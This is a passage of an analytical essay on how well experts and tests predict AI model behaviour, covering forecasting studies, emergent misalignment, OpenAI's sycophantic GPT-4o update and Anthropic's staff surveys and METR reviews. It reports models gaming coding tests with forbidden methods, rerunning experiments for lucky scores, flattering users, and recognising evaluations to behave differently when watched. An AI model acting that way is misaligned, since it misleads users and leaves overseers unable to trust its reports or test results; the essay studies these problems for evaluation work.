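Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from recent conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model. Predictors read a summary of each method, without the results, and said which had scored better on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

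The human predictors were 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five worked on each of five topics, including alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. About two-thirds had published on their topic. They averaged nine minutes per prediction and judged 45 pairs in all. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of older pairs, connected it to a search tool for papers, and compared its predictions with the researchers'.

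| Predictor | Share right | What guessing would give |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five researchers on each topic | 48.9% | 50% |
| Best researcher on each topic, picked afterwards | 60.0% | About 69% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% | At most 50% |

The 60% is no evidence that any of the researchers have the skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic after seeing the scores. If five people guessed on nine pairs by flipping coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

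A sample of 45 pairs is also too small to prove incompetence. The researchers' majority votes were right on 22, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 63%. The AI system got 29 right, only seven more. Its skill is much better established because Wen and colleagues also ran it on their full set of 1,585 pairs, where it was right 77% of the time. The researchers never attempted the full set, and the 45 pairs seem to have been harder than average.

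Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance. It improved after training on 6,000 older pairs labelled with the winner. In a separate test with 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering did not help, perhaps because the reasoning it had learned from was poor. Learning from thousands of cases with a clear verdict on each fits Kahneman and Klein's account of how intuition develops. Human researchers see far fewer results from their own work. People needed an average of 103 hours to try out each of the unpublished ideas, and at that rate one person would need about 300 working years to see 6,000 results.

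The main weakness of this study as evidence about expertise on AI behaviour is that it only tested whether people could predict which method wins on a set of benchmarks. That skill is part of knowing how a change will alter a model, but a researcher could be very bad at it and still know exactly when Claude will refuse a request.

### A survey taken before the surprise

Before publishing their discovery of emergent misalignment, Betley's team took the unusual step of surveying researchers who did not know the findings. The team gave them a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans described the survey in the announcement of the result, which Zvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*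 quotes.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this "a little survey". He doesn't say there or in the announcement how many people responded. The answers also can't be compared with chance, because they are ratings of surprise rather than probabilities. Someone who gave the real result a 10% chance and every invented one 1% would have called the real result surprising and still shown insight. The team was also asking about a finding that had startled the people who made it, and such a finding is bound to be harder to predict than the result of an ordinary experiment.

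Even so, the survey is a useful check on hindsight, since it is easy to say a result was expected once it is known. After the paper came out, some people said on Twitter that they had expected its finding. One told Evans that the result seemed fairly straightforward. When Evans replied that the surveyed researchers had not expected it, the critic said he disagreed with them. Janus thought very few people would have expected the finding and asked why those who called it obvious had never said so beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't have predicted the outcome. Colin Fraser had predicted that altering some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but the result still surprised him.

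Expert referees also disagreed about how surprising the result was. In the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the paper, one referee called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising", while another thought it "readily explicable". Earlier research had found a single direction in models' activations that controls whether they refuse a request, so narrow training might switch off refusal everywhere.

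*Emergent Misalignment* already included an experiment that bears on this explanation. Betley, Tan and colleagues had also trained a model to accept harmful requests. It was much more willing to help with them than the insecure-code model, but it behaved better on a range of other tests. Losing the ability to refuse is therefore different from becoming malicious. Someone who had relied on the referee's explanation in advance would probably have predicted a compliant model and been wrong about its other behaviour.

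The team that discovered the result had no theory that led them to it. For an earlier project, they had trained models to write insecure code and then tested whether the models could describe their own habits. They also asked the models how well aligned they were with human values, and the models rated themselves low. The team then checked whether those ratings were accurate. In this one case, the models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour better than the surveyed researchers did.

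In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) have since taken a similar precaution. They asked safety researchers to predict the results of six experiments in advance and graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

### Predictions hidden in proposals

A researcher who proposes training to fix a model's fault is also predicting that the training will reduce it. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected 30 such proposals, covering seven faults, from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the faults in the study, which included deception and sycophancy, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

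Chen and colleagues tested each proposal by training a small open model three times, with different random starting conditions. Each proposal's score was the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the training closed. A proposal scored zero if it changed nothing or significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal scored above zero.

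The scoring rule makes that result sound worse than it is. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the shares of the gap closed on *n* tests, the score is (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*). An idea that closes 30% of the gap on three tests and none on a fourth therefore scores zero. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to reward methods that work on all the tests. It makes sense for that purpose, but a researcher could be right about most of the tests and get no credit.

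Teams of AI agents attempted the same faults, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault and could adjust after each score, while the researchers had about four ideas per fault and no chance to revise them. If the agents' methods and the researchers' ideas were of equal quality, the best one would still come from the agents about 97% of the time on any one fault, and the agents would win on all seven more than 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

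They also ran a better test of foresight. In 30 new runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others they chose their own starting point. The two sets performed about equally well. If the researchers had known which directions were promising, their ideas should have given the agents an advantage. Some of that advantage may have disappeared because the agents read the same literature in both cases and could abandon the human idea after a fair try. The 28 researchers may also not have been the best available. Chen and colleagues note that people at the leading laboratories might have more time, resources and incentive to produce better ideas.

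In practice, fast feedback can make up for a lack of talent at prediction. A researcher's first guess matters little when an experiment takes half an hour, as most of these did, because anyone can test a hundred more, but it matters a great deal when a single training run takes months.

### AI systems as rival predictors

Anyone who pays for a specialist's prediction can now compare it with an AI system's. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five recent models in October on 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. The models saw the original program, its score and the proposed change, and had to predict the new score. For example, a program that identified who wrote spooky stories had an error score of 0.432. Adding a second statistical model and averaging the two sets of predictions cut the error to 0.361.

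Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the five, with an *R*² of 0.49, and the weakest scored 0.13. *R*² runs from 0, when predictions bear no relation to results, to 1, when all the points lie on a straight line. A score of 0.49 means that the predictions account for about half of the variance in the outcomes.

The models were better at predicting whether a change would help or hurt. Opus was right 82% of the time and the weakest model 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing. But all five models underestimated the size of effects to some degree. *R*² does not capture this error, because predictions that were all half the correct size would still get a perfect *R*². When a change was large, Opus typically predicted only about 60% of the true effect.

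Their skill also varied a lot from task to task. Opus's predictions had an *R*² of 0.94 for changes to a program that detects toxic comments and 0.39 for changes to one that identifies dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Kahneman and Klein found the same unevenness in human professions. Neither an AI predictor's average score nor a person's job title shows how their skill varies between tasks.

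Bansal and colleagues had no human predictors, so their study can't show whether specialists would have done better. They also asked for half of the ideas to be changes that would worsen the score. They describe these as plausible proposals rather than deliberate breakages, but a predictor might still find it easier to spot a bad idea than to rank several sincere attempts at improvement. The outcomes were ordinary performance scores, so the study didn't test whether a model can predict that another model will start lying to its users.

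The results are still a marked change from 2025, when Wen and colleagues found that models without special training did no better than chance at choosing between research ideas. The tasks differ too much to measure the improvement. But an organisation that wants to know whether a change in training will help should probably ask a leading model as well as its own staff, and record how often each is right.

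### Knowing which predictions to trust

Specialists who are right only one time in five can still be useful if they know when they are right. A doctor who can diagnose only a fifth of cases, but always knows which fifth, is worth listening to on those. The best evidence on whether experts can tell when they are right comes from fields other than AI.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. One group of experts wrote the questions and a separate group, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered those in their own specialties. The experts who answered were right about 20% of the time, while 15 AI models scored between 14% and 26%. There is no single score for guessing, because 40% of the questions were multiple-choice and the rest asked for a number or a written answer. Someone who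 guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%, so the experts had some ability to predict the results, but not much.

The specialists were much better at judging their own limits. For each question, they rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating, and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models' ratings of their own predictions were nearly worthless, because the models were right about 20% of the time whether they had called a question easy or impossible.

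The models did better on the questions that the human experts had rated as predictable. This suggests that the experts had recognised something about the questions, such as whether the answer followed from a well-established principle. An adviser who can tell which questions are predictable can be useful even if they are no better than a machine at answering them.

These figures also show that the experts could rarely make a confident prediction. Overall accuracy was only 20%, so questions with an 80% success rate can't have made up more than about a fifth of the total. On the rest, a well-calibrated expert would usually have been right to say that the experiment had to be run to find out.

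AI specialists may be worse at predicting how AI systems behave than physicists and chemists are at predicting results in their own fields. Physics and chemistry have old, reliable principles, and a scientist learns over a career which kinds of result follow from them. AI researchers have had much less time to learn, and the systems they study change every few months.

A 2025 METR trial gives a reason for caution about specialists' predictions. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them about 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The outside specialists in economics and machine learning whom METR consulted had predicted even larger time savings than the developers had.

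The developers had used the tools for hours on familiar work, which should have trained their judgement, but they had no comparison. Nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never learns that it might have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. Heavy users have the same problem when they judge their own prompts.

The trial was small, used the tools of early 2025, and measured the effect of AI on people, not what a model would do. The slowdown also seems to be out of date. In early 2026 METR reported that AI was probably making developers faster, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many developers did not want to do their tasks without AI. The current size of the effect doesn't change the finding about self-knowledge. Skilled people misjudged whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work,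 even after finishing it.

### Why disagreement limits accuracy

Outsiders often can't check whether specialists are right, but they can see how much specialists agree. When a question has a single right answer, the level of agreement sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If specialists split 60 to 40 on whether a model will sabotage a task, at least 40% of them are wrong. Over many such questions, their average accuracy can't exceed the average share who chose the more popular answer.

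*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how far AI safety researchers agree when they score research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model had written the proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

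When the researchers compared proposals for the same question, their first preferences matched those of colleagues in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, but these cases made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

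If two specialists answer yes-or-no questions and agree on a share *A* of them, their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + *A*)/2. Even if they are right every time they agree, only one of them is right each time they disagree. The maximum is 76.5% with 53% agreement and 84% with 68% agreement.

Those ceilings are too high, because specialists who agree are sometimes both wrong. If both specialists have the same accuracy *p*, better than chance, and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Solving for *p* gives (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

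| Agreement between two specialists | Highest possible average accuracy | Accuracy if their mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 76.5% | About 62% |
| 68% | 84% | 80% |
| 77% | 88.5% | About 87% |

If the specialists make the same mistakes, perhaps because they have read the same papers, a given level of agreement implies lower accuracy than the last column shows. Agreement limits how accurate specialists can be on average, but high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the average researcher sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, and so could have been right at most 75.1% of the time. The majority was right on fewer than half of the pairs. The 75.1% also overstates how much the researchers had in common, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. Five people flipping coins would side with their own majority about 69%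 of the time.

The 77% in the table comes from the final version of *TASTE*, which keeps 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues present it as an estimate of expert accuracy, and the best AI model they tested reached 60%. But the figure describes agreement on unusually clear cases, because they selected pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The "right" answer is only that researcher's preference, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced the better research.

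The ceiling applies only to matters of fact, and some of the disagreements were not factual. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to attribute 21% of the disagreements to researchers giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success, which two people can do without either being mistaken. In another 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Experts could fix many such errors by talking to each other before giving advice.

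The largest named category, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Discussion can reveal these differences, but it can't show who is right. At least some of the researchers must have been wrong about the things people consult them on.

Even when a field is evenly split, its best specialist might be right every time. But outsiders can't benefit from that unless they can identify the specialist, and they can't do that by polling the field. A majority can also be more accurate than its average member if people make different mistakes, as with the median forecasts in the tournaments.

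### What a decisive study would look like

A better study would have predictors forecast behaviour directly. They would receive a description of a model and a sample of the data about to be used to fine-tune it. They would then give probabilities for specific results, such as whether the model will lie to users more often, give worse medical advice, or behave differently if the prompt mentions a test.

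The organisers would have to draw the experiments at random from a list fixed in advance that includes dull ones. Researchers tend to remember and publish surprising results, and a study built only from those would make every expert look bad. The experts would all look good if the study used only results that confirmed what everyone already believed.

The organisers would put the same questions to heavy users, theorists, interpretability researchers, experimenters from the laboratories, superforecasters and members of official panels. They would compare these groups' scores with those of some educated people with no special knowledge, a leading AI model, and a simple rule that always predicts no change, because a high score might otherwise show only that the questions were easy. Each predictor would also rate how predictable each result was, as in *SciPredict*, so that the organisers could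 check whose predictions were more accurate for the results they rated as more predictable.

Such a test would need far more questions than Wen and colleagues gave their researchers. At the usual standard of significance, it would take about 200 yes-or-no questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. Comparing two skilled groups would take more. At nine minutes a question, 200 questions would take each predictor about 30 hours. The computing need not be expensive. If each experiment involved half an hour of training on one chip, as in the work by Chen and colleagues, the training would take about 100 hours of chip time, plus time for the tests. Keeping the computing cheap would mean using small models, and skill at predicting those might not extend to the largest ones.

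*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) addresses part of this problem, which is how to predict misalignment from training data. Its instructions ask for ratings of a dataset from 0 to 100 on several features, including whether it teaches a coherent bad character and whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional. In one comparison, a judge examines the training examples with and without a forecast, which isolates what the forecast adds. The same design would work with people. Half of the predictors could see an explanation from simulator theory or a report from an interpretability tool, while the other half saw only the examples. In another comparison, some predictors could first talk to the original model for an hour, to measure how much the conversation helps.

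The organisers could test specialists on hidden dispositions with the same mix of faulty and clean models they would use to test an auditor. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI forecaster to predict the faults of one generation of models from information about the previous one. People could attempt the same task by registering their predictions before each major release. Laboratories now release models often enough that a specialist who did this could build a scored record within a year or two, at least on the faults that testers can find.

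## What happened when experienced judges and formal tests disagreed

When a good test score conflicts with a tester's unease, laboratories have to choose between them without waiting for a decisive study. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 and wrongly went with the test scores. It then published a frank account of how it made the mistake, and people have since used the case to argue for trusting experienced testers over tests.

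### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

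OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, while safety evaluations tested mostly for harm that a malicious user could do. In an A/B test, OpenAI compared the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of people using the old one. Experienced model designers also spent a good deal of time talking to the model, which staff call "vibe checks".

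The evaluations generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective remarks, and it chose to release it.

By Sunday it was clear that the model was not only flattering people but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to block launches over faults such as deception or a bad personality on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good.

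In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the tests and trials overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI drew much the same lesson.

The testers who sensed a problem talked about the model's tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. If a tester had reported that the model told distressed people what they wanted to hear, OpenAI would have had a reason to stop the launch, and a colleague could have checked the claim in an afternoon with fifty prompts. A complaint that the tone was off might have meant only that the model had become too chatty. Researchers got neonatal nurses to identify the cues behind their hunches by asking about particular cases. OpenAI might have done the same with its testers,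 but it does not mention trying to in its account.

The tests hadn't really contradicted the testers either. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the launch process. The A/B test was worse than no test, because it counted the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the fault. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, so the result would have looked good whether or not the testers were right.

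Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, made a related objection in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests, and raised the question of what a test for sycophancy would have shown. If such a test would have caught the fault, the case supports using better tests at least as much as it supports trusting hunches.

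### Asking the staff when the tests run out

OpenAI's testers were uneasy about a model that had done well on its tests, whereas at Anthropic, staff judgement has replaced tests as the source of reassurance about models that did too well on them.

Anthropic's policy called for extra precautions once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its tests were designed to rule this out, since a model that failed tasks any junior researcher could do couldn't replace one. Passing the tests didn't show that a model could replace a junior researcher, because the job involves much more than the tests cover. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 was supposed to rule out this ability. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, so the test could no longer rule out the ability.

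Anthropic had also been asking its staff, and it published their answers in its system cards, the documents that describe how a laboratory tested a new model.

| Model | Date | Staff asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 | Nobody thought so |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 | Nobody thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | Nobody thought it met the threshold, but two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
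| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | Two said it already could, three that it probably could within three months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | One said it already could, four gave it a 50% chance within three months |

The first surveys were tiny. For Opus 4, Anthropic surveyed four researchers, who each spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. All four said it couldn't do the job, but even if half the company had thought it could, four people picked at random would all have said no about 6% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also asked for estimates of how much the model increased productivity. Six of the seven people surveyed gave one, ranging from 15% to about 100%.

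The rule for reading the answers was lenient. A model stayed below the threshold if fewer than half of the staff surveyed thought it could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Opus 4.5, mostly from among its heaviest users of Claude for coding. Eight of them could have said the model could replace a junior researcher, and it could still have stayed below the threshold.

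The decision about Opus 4.6 depended most heavily on staff opinion. The model had passed most of the automated tests, and Anthropic wrote that its decision rested "primarily" on the survey. This time Anthropic set no passing mark in advance. It also chose people from general research and maintenance roles instead of concentrating on heavy users, because heavy users' jobs may be unusually easy to automate. That is a sensible reason, but a change in the answers since November could be due to the different respondents as much as to the model.

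Five of the 16 gave answers suggesting the model had reached the threshold or soon would. Several had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was 0 out of 16.

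Checking puzzling answers is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the alarming ones, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. Suppose four of 16 people really think a model could do the job, and a quarter of each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people will say yes, three of them by mistake. Rechecking those six lowers the count to three, one below the true number, because nobody rechecks the person who meant yes but said no.

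METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey in detail. The least worrying answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. The wording also favoured a reassuring answer, because a heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR doubted that people could judge such things well, because it had earlier found that developers misjudged how AI affected their own speed. The reported zero was also wrong. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

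Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an outsider whom Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, didn't expect the model to be dangerous, but he worried that the staff might be subject to groupthink and to professional and social pressure.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The staff therefore seem to have been right, although the survey could not have established that they were.

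They may have been right because they saw something the tests didn't measure. In one test, Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300 times. Staff who used the same model every day said that it lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Both findings can be true, because the test had one clear goal and an automatic score, unlike most research. People quickly learn whether a model can do their work today, but they get no feedback on what it could do after three more months of improvements to its tools, which was also part of the question.

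Formal tests and experts also disagreed in biology. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. More than a dozen experts then tried it and found it useful for speed and breadth but not consistently able to produce new ideas. Anthropic concluded from their findings and its own risk modelling that the model was still below the relevant danger threshold.

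The disagreement is easier to settle when the judge can point to the problem. Staff who read the transcripts of Opus 4.5's coding tests found that it had earned some of its high scores with methods the task forbade, and anyone shown the transcripts could confirm this. Once people could describe the problem, they could also test for it automatically. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Claude to compare results across tests, and this check caught the same kind of violation.

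With Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied even more openly on judgement. It suspected that discussion would have softened the five worrying survey answers, but this time it didn't go back to the respondents. It made its decision mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic called this a "qualitative judgment" by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and admitted that the basis for it was hard to explain.

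Anthropic did publish examples of the model's weaknesses. In one, a user asked about Anthropic's own software interface, and the model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user suggested a test that immediately settled the question. In another, the model reran identical code in about 160 experiments, mostly to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. Outsiders can tell from these examples that the weaknesses are real, but not how common they are, because Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate a decision it had already made.

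Anthropic described the survey as consistent with the model not being able to replace a researcher. A commenter discussing Zvi's review of the system card explained that Zvi objected to this wording because the useful question was whether the results ruled out the model being able to replace one, and they didn't.

### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had changed the threshold. One way to cross the new one was for automation to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

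METR was allowed to read a private version of the same report, which was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true one might plausibly exceed two. METR used the private numbers to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

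In this case, the insiders had the right measurement. The public statement was true of 1.97, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to its own limit.

METR also spent 11 weeks on a wider investigation, for which Anthropic provided internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. In passages Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

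Staff using the strongest internal model reported a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, they said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This figure and the index's 1.9 can both be right, because a company's research may not go 12 times faster when each person does 12 times as much. Anthropic had argued in April that doubling everyone's productivity would fall well short of doubling progress. But nobody could have worked out the index's figure from the staff's without measuring progress separately, and METR called the self-reports challenging to interpret.

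Outside specialists didn't do well either. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold also depended on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR thought most of it was. If the pace had doubled and AI caused between half and all of the increase, AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On November 10, Anthropic said in the amended S-1, the securities filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones, so its statement doesn't settle whether METR was right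 about the July models.

The public can't settle it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that publishing what was driving the speed-up might help other developers go faster.

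Outside evaluators may soon have to rely even more on judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report published two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural test can also lose its value because the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1% of real conversations. If it behaved the same way under test, 300 test conversations would miss the fault only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would be fairly reassuring. But if it detected 90% of the tests and behaved well in those, the 300 conversations would miss the fault about 74% of the time, and a clean result would provide very little reassurance.

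Evaluators have tried to track whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it says it is being tested. Opus 4.6 said so less often than its predecessor. But Anthropic said, in a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that other analyses suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The drop may therefore mean only that the model comments less on what it recognises.

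Relying on experienced testers instead, as people sometimes suggest, may not solve this problem, because a tester probing a model for faults is also running a test, and often an obvious one. A model that can recognise a formal evaluation may also recognise a tester who starts by asking what it would do if nobody were watching. The tester's impression then loses value for the same reason as the score. GPT-4o's testers did not face this difficulty because the update was sycophantic with everyone, including them, so they could observe the fault.

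Observations from real work are more useful because a model fixing staff's actual code, rather than responding to a scenario invented to tempt it, is less likely to be performing for evaluators. The daily experience behind the Mythos Preview decision has this advantage, but it wouldn't reveal how the model would act with powers that nobody at the company has given it.

### The missing count of false alarms

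OpenAI published an account of the GPT-4o update because the launch went badly. If the update had been harmless, the company would have had no reason to do so, and nobody outside it would know that some testers had thought the update felt off.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not said what the testers thought of any except the April one, which failed. Their judgement would be impressive if they were uneasy only about that update. It would be less so if they felt uneasy about every update, because they would then have been right about the April one regardless. The table shows what outsiders would need to know to tell these two kinds of tester apart.

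| | The model had a serious fault | The model had no such fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers warned** | Vindicated warning: likely to become public, as with GPT-4o | False alarm: almost never public |
| **Testers did not warn** | Missed fault: the public may learn of the fault, but seldom that the testers had been content | Correct silence: the launch is public, but the testers' opinion is not |

The public record leaves out almost all of the false alarms raised by experienced testers and many of the faults they missed. Without the false alarms, nobody can work out how often a warning is justified. The missed faults matter just as much, because a tester could be right in every warning and still overlook most faults.

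Even the GPT-4o case doesn't fit into one cell. "Some" testers thought the model felt off, which suggests that others did not and so missed the fault. If a warning counts only when it names the problem, then all the testers missed it, as far as OpenAI's account shows.

One false alarm did become public. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it did not know how easily produced text might affect the world. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the model harmless in hindsight and the concern highly reasonable at the time. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI was worried about the technology's effects, not about odd behaviour in the model. But Zvi's distinction also applies to testers, whose warnings may have been worth heeding even when they turn out to be wrong. If a laboratory punished every false alarm, its testers would soon stop reporting real faults.

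OpenAI's promise to let qualitative warnings block launches is sensible, but it will make the testers' record harder to assess. When a launch goes ahead despite a warning, public use eventually shows whether the warning was justified. A blocked launch provides no such evidence, so the testers could appear right every time even if some of their warnings were mistaken.

Laboratories could solve this by keeping a log. Before seeing any test results or talking to each other, each tester would record how likely they think it is that a new version has a fault serious enough to require its withdrawal or repair within, say, 30 days. They would describe what seemed wrong and attach the conversations that gave them that impression. Testers with no concerns would have to record that too, because otherwise nobody could tell how often they missed a serious fault. The log would have to include every version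 tested, even those the company never released.

Someone who hadn't seen the testers' answers would later decide whether each version had a serious fault, using a definition fixed in advance. Blocked versions would need further investigation. OpenAI's planned "alpha" stage, in which volunteers try a model before launch, could provide some of the evidence, and so could tests designed around what the testers had noticed. The company could also give testers the old and new versions without telling them which was which, and sometimes give them the same version twice. How often testers reported a change between identical versions would show how prone they are to false alarms.

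Five major updates a year would be far too few to score any tester. But OpenAI says it often tests many small training changes separately before combining them, and it could also log the testers' opinions on those. If one version in ten had a serious fault, 50 versions would include about five, which is enough to identify a tester who warns about everything but not to rank several good ones.

Staff surveys could provide scores of the same kind with little extra work. METR recommended letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option for a chance below 1%. The February question about Opus 4.6 was already close to a forecast with a deadline in May. If Anthropic had asked for percentages and defined what would count as replacing a researcher, it could have scored all 16 respondents that spring.

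## Whether closeness to the models or their makers distorts judgement

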